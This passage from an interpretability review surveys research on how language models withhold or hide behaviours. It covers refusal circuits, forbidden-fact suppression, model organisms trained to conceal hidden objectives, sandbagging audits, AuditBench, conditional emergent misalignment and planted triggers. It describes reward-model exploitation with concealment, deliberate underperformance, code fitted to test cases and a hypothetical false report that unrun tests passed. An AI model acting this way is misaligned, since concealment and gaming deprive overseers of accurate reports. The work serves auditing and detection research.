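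Some of the differences in the comparison with ORPO may also come from the training data. ORPO needs pairs of answers, so Nguyen and colleagues used a different selection of examples from the same sources. Makou and colleagues showed that patching scores can also vary between equally good explanations of one model. Even so, a researcher should not expect components found in one model to be the refusal circuit in a version trained differently.

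### Reading an answer that the model withholds

None of these studies traces a particular answer through the network, but a probe can sometimes recover one from the activations. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) used jailbreak prompts to get numerical answers to questions that chat models tend to refuse, such as the average IQ of a country's people. They then gave the model the neutral text "This document describes", followed by the country's name, and trained a linear probe to predict the model's earlier answer from its activations. For the IQ question, the correlation between the probe's predictions and the model's answers was above 0.8.

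Probes trained on the base model's activations and answers sometimes predicted the chat model's withheld answers about as well, which suggests that the relevant representations survived the later training. But the answers may be guesses rather than stored figures. If the model bases its guess on a country's wealth, a probe that detects wealth will predict the guess. The neutral sentence also doesn't prompt the model to withhold anything, so to learn how an answer fails to reach the output, researchers need to examine a run in which the model withholds it.

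In *Forbidden Facts*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied answers withheld because of an instruction rather than a trained refusal. They told Llama-2-7b-chat to answer truthfully in one word but never to say a forbidden word, and had it complete sentences such as "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of". The forbidden word was either the correct answer, "California", or an irrelevant word such as "Florida". Forbidding the correct answer reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

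The final residual stream is a sum of 1,057 parts: the original token vector, the outputs of 1,024 attention heads and the outputs of 32 MLP layers. Wang and colleagues started with a run in which an irrelevant word was forbidden and replaced each part, one at a time, with its value from a run in which the answer was forbidden. This measures each part's direct effect on the output, excluding its influence on later components. Replacing just the 35 most important parts, 28 heads and seven MLP layers, suppressed the answer as strongly as replacing all of them.

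For the main heads, the mechanism works roughly as follows:

1. Earlier layers process both the forbidden word in the instructions and the sentence to complete.
2. At the position where the model will answer, the heads attend to the forbidden word. The ten most important give it 20% of their attention on average, compared with 0.9% for the other heads.
3. What these heads copy is reversed in sign. When such a head reads "California", it lowers the logit of "California" more than that of other words.

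The attention heads attended more strongly to the forbidden word when it was the correct answer. Some of them must therefore receive information about both the prohibition and the likely answer, which suggests that the model still computed the answer it was not allowed to give.

This account is incomplete. One of the 12 most important heads placed just 0.04% of its attention on the forbidden word, and Wang and colleagues could not fully explain how any head detects the word. They did show that the condition that triggers the gate differs from the written rule. With the irrelevant word "floor" forbidden, Llama answered "California" with a probability of 96.3%. When they added that the assistant was "from California", the probability fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Just mentioning the word had reduced its odds by a factor of about 120. When they restored the most important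 suppressing head to its earlier activation, "California" became the top answer again, at 37.3%.

### Harm pressure

*Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) provides the closest view of a trained model withholding a harmful answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of the study's two-choice questions. When a sentence before the question stated that the user meant to do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. This is close to chance, so the model may have withheld about half of the answers, or it may no longer have been able to distinguish the options reliably.

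The researchers considered three explanations. The first was that harmful intent changes which answer the model represents as correct. A feature that marks correct answers became weaker, but in 93% of cases it was still more active on the right option than on the wrong one. The second was that the model selects the right answer and a later component reverses the choice. If so, the attention heads that normally select the answer would still attend to the right option, but under harm pressure they often attended to the wrong one. This left the third explanation, that something interferes with the attention itself.

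A head's attention depends on *queries* and *keys*. The query comes from the position to which the head will write, and there is a key for each position from which it can read. (These keys are separate from the key vectors of MLP neurons.) The larger the dot product of a query and a key, the more attention that position gets. Since both depend on the features present at their positions, the score is approximately a sum of contributions from pairs of features, one on each side. Goel and colleagues found two pairs that compete:

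1. On an ordinary question, a "need an answer" feature in the query matches the "correct answer" feature in the right option's key. This raises the score, and the head copies the right option forward.
2. When the user has stated a harmful purpose, "harm detection" features become active on the options, and a feature that the researchers call "refuse and redirect" becomes active in the query.
3. The refusal feature and the harm features interact negatively, which lowers the attention score. In a standard answer-selecting head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random pairs of features. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature.
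4. If the right option seems more harmful than the wrong one, it can lose more attention than it gained from being correct. The head then copies the wrong option.

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the competition. The match between "need an answer" and "correct answer" adds 3 to the score, and the refusal feature subtracts 4 times the strength of the harm feature, which is 1 on the right option and 0.2 on the wrong one. The last column gives the accuracy that Goel and colleagues measured in the corresponding experiment.

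| Condition | Score of right option | Score of wrong option | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harmful intent | 3 | 0 | 100% |
| Harmful intent | −1 | −0.8 | 48.1% |
| Refusal feature suppressed | 3 | 0 | 93% |
| Harm feature increased to 1 on wrong option | −1 | −4 | 81% |
| Harm feature removed from right option | 3 | −0.8 | Not consistently restored |

Two results support the account. Suppressing the refusal feature gave 93% accuracy, and the researchers obtained the same accuracy when they suppressed it only in the queries of some middle-layer heads, so the feature blocks the answer by changing where those heads attend. The 81% result, from increasing the harm feature on the wrong option, is harder to explain in any other way, because making the wrong answer seem more harmful helped the model choose the right one.

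Under the simple account, removing the harm feature from the right option should restore the answer, but in the last row it did not do so reliably. Goel and colleagues suggest that the model may represent harm with several features across many layers, so that suppressing one leaves the others in place. They also found that parts of the activations outside their feature dictionary interact with the refusal feature. The gate is therefore easier to identify in this model than the detector.

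In Llama 2, heads attend to the forbidden word and reduce its logit, whereas in Haiku, heads fail to attend to the right option, so it often doesn't reach the position where the model answers. A logit lens at that position might show a forbidden fact becoming more likely and then less likely in Llama 2, but might never show the right letter in Haiku under harm pressure. Someone who looked only at that position could wrongly conclude that Haiku had no correct answer.

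The role of attention also seems to conflict with what Cheng and colleagues found. When they held all attention scores at their unsteered values, refusal steering lost only 8.83% of its effect, so their vectors mostly changed what heads copied, not where they attended. But they measured whether a model refused in free text, while Haiku had to choose between two letters. A refusal signal could produce the words of a refusal by one route and block access to an answer by another.

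Haiku's base model answered all 129 questions correctly even with the harmful statement, so the change in behaviour came from later training. Goel and colleagues do not know whether that training built the mechanism or began using an existing one. They describe the work as preliminary, but the findings may extend beyond multiple-choice questions. The refusal feature also interacts negatively with a feature for listed medical symptoms. When a user asks for a diagnosis, Haiku usually gives the symptoms little attention and recommends a doctor. They found a similar pattern when users ask for a fake invoice and the model offers a template for a legitimate one.

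## Tests on models with deliberately planted behaviours

The researchers who studied harm pressure in Claude 3.5 Haiku could check their account only by running more experiments on the same model. Nobody had designed the mechanism, so they had no known correct answer to compare with theirs. Most work on penalised behaviours has this problem. Failures are especially hard to interpret, because when a tool finds nothing, the tool may be bad or there may be nothing to find.

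Model organisms provide part of the missing answer, because researchers know which behaviour they planted and can check whether an auditor who doesn't know finds it. After the first round of training, a model will often describe its behaviour when asked, which would make the test too easy, so researchers usually train it further to discourage this.

Training penalises such a model for admitting its planted behaviour. The behaviour itself continues, and the model may still be able to describe it. Getting the model to confess therefore requires overcoming the penalty, but detecting the behaviour directly does not, because the penalty was never meant to remove it.

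### A hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to exploit systematic errors in reward models and to conceal that it was doing so. Anthropic, which ran the study, had four human teams investigate the model without knowing its objective, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). This is good evidence that a skilled team can uncover a concealed objective, but it doesn't show how much any one tool contributed.

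Later studies gave the same task to AI agents. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools succeeded 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

Anthropic also released a copy of the model based on Llama 3.3 70B. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Introspection Adapters* to test a way of making models describe their own behaviour. They finetuned hundreds of models to have known behaviours, then trained a single LoRA adapter to make each model state its own. When asked 100 general questions, the copy described 16 of its 52 behaviours with the adapter attached, compared with two without the adapter. But its answers never included the aim that connects the 52, which is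 to score well with reward models, so an auditor would have had no way to predict further behaviours from them.

Agents found this root cause more often with *natural language autoencoders* than with other tools. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The two are trained to make the rebuilt activation close to the original. Agents with these descriptions could also succeed without seeing the data that had made the model misbehave, unlike agents in earlier work.

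The descriptions often contain false details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were more reliable than specific ones, and that claims repeated at several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check these claims only against the text the model was reading, so the reliability of claims about the model's thinking is less certain.

### Secrets that a model denies having

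Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, compared methods on three simpler kinds of secret:

- **A word.** A version of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a word, such as "gold", but never says it. The word does not appear in its training data, so it has to work out the word from the hints it learns to give.
- **An instruction.** A version of Llama 3.3 70B follows an instruction encoded in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, without revealing what the instruction says.
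- **The user's gender.** Another version of Gemma 2 answers as if the user were a woman (or, in a second copy, a man), but denies knowing the user's gender.

A smaller language model, acting as the auditor, saw one exchange with the secret-keeping model, along with the output of one tool, and had to guess the secret. The table gives its scores out of 100. For the word and the gender, the score is the percentage of correct guesses. For the instruction, it is a rating of how close the best of five guesses came.

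| What the auditor received | Word, when asked for a hint | Word, when asked for the secret | Instruction, when asked | Gender, when asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exchange alone | 42 | 1 | 13 | 50 |
| Logit lens words | 84 | 4 | 21 | 66 |
| Words whose input vectors best match the activation | 85 | 3 | 52 | 58 |
| Descriptions of sparse autoencoder features | 62 | 1 | 26 | 87 |
| Reply to a prefilled opening | – | 4 | 96 | 95 |
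| Text written in the user's role | – | 7 | 97 | 98 |

The methods in the last two rows need no access to the model's internals. *Prefilling* starts the model's answer with words such as "My secret is:" and lets the model continue. In the other method, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. Both methods recovered the instruction and the gender almost every time. The training against disclosure had therefore left the knowledge available and tied the secrecy largely to how the assistant normally begins a reply. Among the outcomes of a penalty, this counts as gated disclosure, with a condition that was easy to change.

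The word was harder to recover. Cywiński and colleagues found that training had strongly suppressed the English word, and that asking for it in another language improved the results. Training seems to have blocked that particular output more than disclosure in general.

A tool's success can also depend heavily on when the researcher uses it. The logit lens raised the auditor's accuracy from 42% to 84% when the model was giving hints about its secret word, but reached only 4% when the model was refusing to reveal it. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model needs the word to write a hint but not to write a refusal, so it may not represent the word while refusing.

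The control used the same readings from the original Gemma, which has no secret word. These lowered the auditor's accuracy from 42% to between 9% and 30%. The useful readings must therefore have come from the planted secret, and irrelevant readings can make a weak auditor less accurate than it would be with none.

An earlier study of a similar word-guessing model, *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025), located the secret more precisely. It reports that, when the secret word was "smile", a single sparse autoencoder feature at layer 32 corresponded to the word and was strongly active at several tokens of a response that did not contain it. This identifies where the model represents the secret, but an experimenter would still need to ablate the feature to learn whether the hints depend on it.

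### Activation oracles

All these tools produce words or features that somebody has to interpret. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, instead trained a language model to answer questions about activations. An *activation oracle* is a finetuned copy of the model it examines, and works as follows:

1. Run the model under examination on a prompt and save one or more activations $v_i$ from a middle layer.
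2. Give the oracle a question, such as "What is the secret word?", preceded by one placeholder token for each saved activation.
3. After the oracle's second layer, add each saved activation to the residual stream $h_i$ at its placeholder, scaled to the same length:

$$h_i'=h_i+\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}.$$

4. Let the oracle continue and write its answer.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's system prompt, answering yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicting the words before or after the saved activations. None of the training activations came from a finetuned model, so reading a planted secret is well outside the oracle's training.

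The scaling lets one oracle accept activations from different layers, but it discards their overall length. If the input is the difference between a model's activations before and after training, a tiny change and a large one in the same direction become identical inputs. The oracle's output could then describe what training changed, but not whether the change was large enough to matter.

When the secret-keeping models were asked directly, the oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads internals. On the encoded instruction it scored 59%, compared with 52%. The first result qualifies Cywiński and colleagues' explanation. If the word were absent during refusals, no tool could find it there, so some of the earlier failures were probably due to the tools. Part of the improvement could come from guessing, since the secrets are common words and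 the oracle is a capable language model. Testing the oracle on the original Gemma would show how much of it does.

The second result is weaker evidence about the model's internals. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. The prompt in this test contained the encoded instruction, and Llama 3.3 can partly decode Base64 without extra training. An oracle made from Llama could therefore have recovered the encoded instruction and decoded it itself. This does not explain the result for the secret word, because the prompt does not contain that word.

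### AuditBench

The tests described so far used only a few models, so it was hard to tell whether a tool had succeeded because it was good or because the training had made those models easy to read. Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to separate these possibilities. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, all playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

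Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour in two ways. In *transcript distillation*, they trained a model on 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In *synthetic document finetuning*, they trained a model on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which researchers had observed PRISM-4 behaving that way, so the training data described the behaviour but contained no examples of it.

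They then trained each model against confession, also in two ways. An automated attacker questioned another language model, which had been told to act as PRISM-4, until that model confessed, and an editor model removed the admissions from its replies. Supervised finetuning taught the target to give the edited replies. KTO used the same kind of replies as desirable examples and the original confessions as undesirable ones, so it penalised confession explicitly. The 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession give 56 models.

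Sheshadri and colleagues report in their project summary that, before this second stage, models trained on transcripts confessed in response to about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents to about 51%. KTO reduced these rates to about 1% and 2%. The 9% is surprising because the transcript-trained models had seen only examples of the behaviour, not descriptions of it.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model being tested and write that model's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

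The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with chat alone. Letting it prefill answers or write in the user's role made no difference. Success rose above 50% when another model generated many varied prompts for the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call scaffolding. The best tool, at 58.0%, was scaffolded *text completion*, in which the model under test continues raw text outside any conversation.

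The five white-box tools, which read or change the model's internals, were a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle and two kinds of steering. Their usefulness depended heavily on how the model had been trained.

| Behaviour taught from | Training against confession | Average effect of white-box tools | Success with scaffolded text completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised finetuning | From 40.2% to 46.9% | 86.6% |
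| Documents | KTO | Down 3.5 points | 82.6% |
| Transcripts | Supervised finetuning | Little change, at about 34% | Modest gain |
| Transcripts | KTO | Down 3.8 points | At most 2.1 points above chat alone |

The 58.0% is an average of two very different results. Each row covers 14 models, so the scores for document-trained models imply an average of about 31% for text completion on transcript-trained models. Text completion probably works so well on the document-trained models because they had learned to reproduce documents about PRISM-4, and completing raw text leads them to write more of the same. A model that picked up a behaviour in some other way would have no such documents to reproduce.

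The white-box tools also differed widely from one another. Steering towards honesty succeeded in 22.3% of runs, much worse than having no tool. The published figures imply that the other four averaged 38–39%, slightly better than chat alone. Some white-box tools may therefore help a little, although none of the five matched the best scaffolded tools.

### Scepticism about regulation

One planted behaviour was to express scepticism about regulating AI whenever a conversation turned to specific legislation. In the model that learned this from documents and had supervised training against confessing it, the investigator found the behaviour in only one of 16 runs using chat alone, but in eight using sparse autoencoder features.

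The tool ran the model on 50 general prompts, such as "What is your goal?", and listed the most active features after filtering out incoherent ones. Several concerned AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The investigator therefore asked the model about AI policy, and then compared its views on regulating AI with its views on regulating other things. The evidence came from the model's answers in these ordinary conversations.

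Sheshadri and colleagues chose this case to illustrate what a tool can do, so the size of the gain isn't typical. The gain also didn't require sparse autoencoders, since the activation oracle led to success in 14 runs, and scaffolded prefilling and text completion in 15 each.

It is also unclear what the features represented. They were active when the model was asked about its goals, which is not a question about legislation, so the planted behaviour should not have been operating. The model had learned from thousands of documents that PRISM-4 is sceptical of AI regulation, and being addressed as PRISM-4 may have been enough to activate that knowledge. In that case, the features represent what the model knows about its behaviour, and they may not be what produces the sceptical answers. Steering them while the model discusses a bill would help to show whether they are.

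### Why a tool can fail

When a tool doesn't help, the information may be absent from its input, the tool may fail to detect it, or the investigator may misuse the tool's output. AuditBench and later work with its models contain examples of all three.

None of the white-box tools helped the investigator find the behaviour in the model that praises Anthropic researchers, probably because the information they needed was absent. Three of the tools read activations only from the same 50 prompts, which the investigator could not change, and the model is unlikely to represent its favouritism until somebody from Anthropic appears. Scaffolded sampling of user messages succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with supervised training against confession. When these models wrote messages in the user's role, they often wrote as Anthropic employees, which revealed the condition that triggers the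 behaviour.

A behaviour may also be absent because the planting failed. All 56 Llama models showed their behaviours more than plain Llama did, but nearly half of the Qwen versions that Kane and colleagues screened did not clearly do so.

The original honesty steering tool performed poorly because of flaws in the tool itself. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) derived a new honesty direction from different pairs of examples and applied it in a way that accounts for the activation's existing projection on the direction. On the models taught from documents, the investigator succeeded 83–91% of the time with this version, compared with 35–39% with the original and 42–44% with no steering. Those models include the ones trained with KTO, so penalising confession had not made the information inaccessible to white-box tools.

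*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also reports much better results on document-trained models with a white-box method. The method takes the difference between a model's weights before and after finetuning and keeps only the dominant direction in each matrix. But success stayed near the baseline on transcript-trained models. The reason is less clear. The weights must encode the behaviour, since the model shows it, but it may not lie along the dominant direction.

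The investigator's misuse of tools is what Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. To measure it, they also tested each tool without an investigator, by giving its output directly to a language model and asking for ten guesses, or by checking whether single outputs contained strong evidence for the true behaviour. Tools that did well on these tests often failed to help the investigator. There were several reasons:

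- It underused them. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the investigator never tried it.
- Some tools distracted it. Investigators that read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program, questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. Half of them spent these questions on ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, and missed behaviours that they would otherwise have found.
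- It could not turn evidence into the right hypothesis. One model fitted its code to specific test cases when a problem was impossible. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code.

A more capable investigator than Claude Haiku 4.5 might reduce this gap, so a tool's low score partly reflects the investigator's ability. Researchers can separate the explanations by changing one part of the test at a time. To check whether the information was absent before, they can run the tool while the model is showing the behaviour. To check whether the tool missed it, they can try another tool on the same activations. If the tool's output contains the answer but the investigator's guesses do not, the investigator missed it.

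### Self-reports and false alarms

Shenoy and colleagues also tested their introspection adapter on AuditBench. The investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with the adapter and 53% with the next best tool in their comparison. The adapter has almost no advantage over scaffolded text completion, for which Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0%. Still, it elicited a correct description of the planted behaviour at least once from 50 of the 56 models, all of which had been trained not to give one.

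On other models with planted behaviours, a very small adapter that changed a single layer in the simplest possible way achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. Such adapters worked best in the middle layers and less well in earlier or later ones. Shenoy and colleagues infer that the knowledge is already accessible and needs only a small change to reach the output. But not all of these models had been trained against confession, so the result does not show where the gate created by such training is.

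The adapter's main weakness is that it makes models report behaviours they don't have, often ones from its own training data. AuditBench cannot measure how serious this is, because every model in it has a planted behaviour, the investigator knows this, and nine wrong guesses carry no penalty if the tenth is right. In a real audit, the model may have no hidden behaviour.

Models without the planted behaviour are important controls in studies of *sandbagging*, or deliberately underperforming on a test. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team built five models, only some of which sandbagged, and another team tried to identify those that did. The second team could not identify them reliably, even though it could prompt the models, examine their internals and retrain them. Finetuning on a single correct demonstration restored the sandbaggers' full performance,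 but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement after training did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Shenoy and colleagues later attached their adapter to two of these sandbagging models, which then claimed some form of sandbagging in 33.0% of responses. AuditBench models, none of which sandbag, did so in 15.8%. The difference is useful for comparing models, but a single claim of sandbagging would be weak evidence that a model sandbags. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an auditing agent identified three saboteurs and flagged neither of two benign models. Those saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, which made the problem much easier.

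### From a name to a circuit

An investigator can score 100% on AuditBench without learning which parts of the network produce a behaviour. The best tool in the original comparison uses only text. AuditBench scores even white-box tools on the descriptions they lead to, and a feature that leads to the right description may play no part in producing the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues know which behaviour each model has and which weights their training changed, but not which components the model uses to produce the behaviour. To test a method for finding circuits, researchers would also have to plant a known mechanism, or check the method's answer by ablation and patching.

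AuditBench would be a good starting point for such a test because each of its models has the planted behaviour in one adapter and the training against confession in a second, which Sheshadri and colleagues trained while holding the first fixed. A researcher could remove the second adapter from one layer at a time and measure which removals bring confessions back, while checking that the behaviour stays the same. This would narrow down which layers suppress confession. Removing the first adapter in the same way would give some idea of which layers hold the learned changes that the behaviour depends on.

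Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues showed that narrow finetuning leaves readable traces even when the model processes unrelated text. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models without unrelated conversations, and tools that read the models' internals were unrealistically good at finding the secret word, so they added ten times as much ordinary chat as secret-related data. Only half of AuditBench's transcripts are ordinary conversation.

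In a more direct comparison, Shenoy and colleagues found that the adapter made the model report a planted behaviour 22–26% of the time when they planted it after training the adapter, but only 8–10% of the time when the behaviour was already in the model on which they trained the adapter. A behaviour that developed during a model's ordinary training would resemble the second case, because there would be no version of the model without it to compare against.

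Natural behaviours could be easier to find in one respect, since most developers have not trained their models to deny them. But a behaviour that developed gradually during reinforcement learning, alongside other useful skills, may have no single adapter, dominant direction or set of documents responsible for it. The most similar AuditBench models are those taught from transcripts and trained with KTO, on which the average success rate across tools was 22.2%.

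## Evidence for when a penalised behaviour is used

An auditor can discover a hidden behaviour, and even the components that produce it, without learning when the behaviour occurs. The AuditBench model that praises people from Anthropic may behave normally with everyone else. To predict whether such a behaviour will appear in a new situation, researchers have to identify the condition that triggers it. Comparing two prompts helps but is not enough, because any two prompts differ in many ways.

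### What would establish a condition

Suppose developers penalise a coding assistant for claiming that its tests passed when it never ran them. These false reports become rare but still turn up in some conversations, and researchers suspect that they depend on whether anyone will review the work. Five kinds of evidence could support this, from weakest to strongest:

1. Prompts that differ only in whether anyone will review the work lead to different rates of false reports.
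2. An internal variable, such as the stream's component along some direction, follows that property and not the wording. It is high for both "nobody will check this" and "the reviewer has left the company", but low for "nobody will use this until we check it".
3. Patching the variable's value from a triggering prompt into a neutral one produces false reports, and patching the neutral value into a triggering prompt stops them.
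4. The patch has much less effect when the researchers hold the carrier at its neutral activity, so the effect passes through the carrier.
5. The account correctly predicts how often false reports appear in contexts that the researchers did not use to develop it.

Patching a variable gives stronger evidence than reading it, because the model may not use a variable that researchers can read. A patch can still work through a dormant pathway, and holding the carrier fixed helps to rule this out. Prediction comes last because an explanation can pass all the other tests on the prompts that suggested it. A correct prediction alone is weaker evidence, since anything that correlates with the real condition will also predict well until it is tested in a context where only one of the two is present.

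### A worked example

Suppose the researchers measure these rates:

| Prompt | Condition variable | Carrier | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Unchanged | Free to respond | 2% |
| Triggering | Unchanged | Free to respond | 40% |
| Neutral | Patched from a triggering prompt | Free to respond | 34% |
| Neutral | Patched from a triggering prompt | Held at its neutral activity | 5% |

The share of the difference that the variable transfers is

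$$\frac{34-2}{40-2}=\frac{32}{38}=84\%,$$

and the share of the patch's effect that passes through the carrier is

$$\frac{34-5}{34-2}=\frac{29}{32}=91\%.$$

The rate on the patched prompts is six points lower than on the triggering ones, perhaps because the triggering prompts have some other property that raises it or because the patch missed part of the variable. With the carrier held fixed, the rate is still three points above neutral, which could be due to a second route or chance. If each rate comes from 200 answers, the 95% interval around the 91% runs from about 80% to 100%. The interval around the 84% is wider, from about 60% to 100%, because it depends on two large, uncertain rates.

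Researchers could also measure the carrier's share by patching only the carrier's activity into neutral prompts, without changing the condition variable. If this gave 31%, the two measurements would agree. If it gave 15%, the carrier alone would account for only 13 of the 32 points. The variable accounts for another three points without the carrier, so the remaining 16 would require both the carrier and something else that the variable changes.

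A high share is weak evidence if the researchers define the carrier too broadly. Everything that affects the next token passes through the last position of the final layer, so holding the entire stream fixed there would always give a share of 100%. As a control, researchers can hold fixed an equally large set of unrelated components, which should leave the rate near 34%.

### Misalignment near training cues

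The most striking behavioural evidence that a penalised behaviour can depend on context concerns *emergent misalignment*. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model trained to write insecure code without telling the user also began to give harmful and deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. Developers can reduce this by mixing good examples into the training data or by training on them afterwards. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these remedies remove the behaviour or restrict it to certain contexts.

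After training on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation, GPT-4o answered eight open questions, such as what it would wish for. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned without a system prompt, but 22.3% were when a system prompt told it to fill in a code template and write its answer as a Python string. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern, with 31.2% misaligned under the coding prompt and at most 2.1% without it. The questions had nothing to do with programming, so a fairly narrow cue triggered a broad behaviour.

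These prompts are not closely matched, since only one has a system prompt. The system prompt also mentions code, imposes a format and asks the model to complete a template, and any of these could be the condition. Another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues used closer pairs. They trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained poisonous ingredients. The trained model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question added "in the maritime industry". The rate was zero for a user bored on a road trip and 8.7% for one bored on a fishing trip. The condition therefore extended beyond recipes to other questions about the sea.

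The experiment closest to a penalty trained models on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. With the coding prompt, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without it. But 0.41% is about ten answers, assuming all 2,400 planned answers were counted. The later training had nearly eliminated the behaviour even when the prompt resembled its cue, so this is much weaker evidence for a hidden condition than the results with mixed data.

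Some of the conditions that trigger a behaviour were hard to guess. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add a prompt during training that gives a reason for the bad behaviour, hoping the model won't show it without the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that teaches it to answer personal questions as Hitler would, with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did so with the training prompt. They also did so at substantial rates when told "When roleplaying, be funny!" or "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

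The last prompt means the opposite of the training prompt, so the condition seems to depend more on shared words than on the instruction's meaning. For a behaviour like this, an internal variable that did not depend on the wording would be the wrong one. The condition also varied between training runs that differed only in random seed. With the prompt about being funny, some models never called themselves Hitler and others did so 90% of the time.

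These experiments show that context affects when a model uses a penalised behaviour, and they give some idea of which contexts matter. Because none of them examined the models' internals, they do not identify a detector or establish that the same carrier is involved in each context.

### Looking for the variable

One candidate for the internal variable is how closely a prompt resembles the harmful training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, averaged a model's activations on the training prompts before finetuning and measured the distance of 822 new prompts from that average. After finetuning, the closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged $-0.73$, compared with $-0.07$ before finetuning.

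This is good evidence that the distances predict the model's answers, because they were measured before the harmful training. But the headline figure overstates how well the method predicts the answer to any one prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at similar distances before computing the correlation, and reported the layer that worked best for each model. For three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more freedom to answer badly. Insecure code was the exception, so open-endedness cannot fully explain the results.

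Distance also failed to predict the effect of small changes to a prompt. Adding a random token to the end of a question could change how harmful the answers were, but the correlation with distance was only $-0.06$ to $-0.12$. A direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the finetuned model's scores on other prompts was a much better predictor, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. So distance probably captures a prompt's broad topic and format but misses something that the model responds to. To test whether distance has any causal role, researchers could patch a prompt's activations towards the training average and see whether the answers get worse.

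When Li and colleagues rewrote advice data as programming tasks, and insecure code as advice, the rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions fell by 52.5% on average. They interpret this as the training becoming less effective. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that, for the advice data, some of the misalignment may instead have moved to prompts that look like code, where the standard questions would not detect it.

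Other researchers have looked for directions that represent misalignment itself. A 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues found that broad and narrow misalignment have distinct linear representations and that models learn the broad one by default. Dubiński and colleagues, who cite the study, suggest that this may help explain how a remedy can suppress misalignment in general while leaving it in certain contexts. But a direction that distinguishes misaligned answers from good ones could belong to the carrier, and finding that direction would not reveal what activates it.

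The relevant direction can also differ between models. In Olmo-3.1-32B, Li and colleagues found that the directions from training on bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but those from bad medical advice and insecure code had a cosine similarity of $-0.04$. Removing the medical model's own direction cut its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model increased them to 15.3%, so a researcher who assumed that the two models shared a mechanism would have made the behaviour worse.

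A competing explanation is that the context activates a character. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that training triggers and persona prompts both act through representations of character, but describes its evidence from persona vectors as correlational. Li and colleagues object that models told to be evil show no consistent relationship between harmfulness and distance from the training data. This is evidence against a general evil persona. However, a model could adopt a bad character only when the prompt resembles its training data, which would produce the relationship they found between harmfulness and distance.

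### Triggers with a known route

Researchers can trace a condition further through a model when they know exactly what it is. Gaperon, a family of English and French language models, has two triggers that were planted during pretraining. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it continue in German. Experiments on these triggers show what a route from a condition to a behaviour can look like, but not how a penalty works, because nobody penalised the models for writing French.

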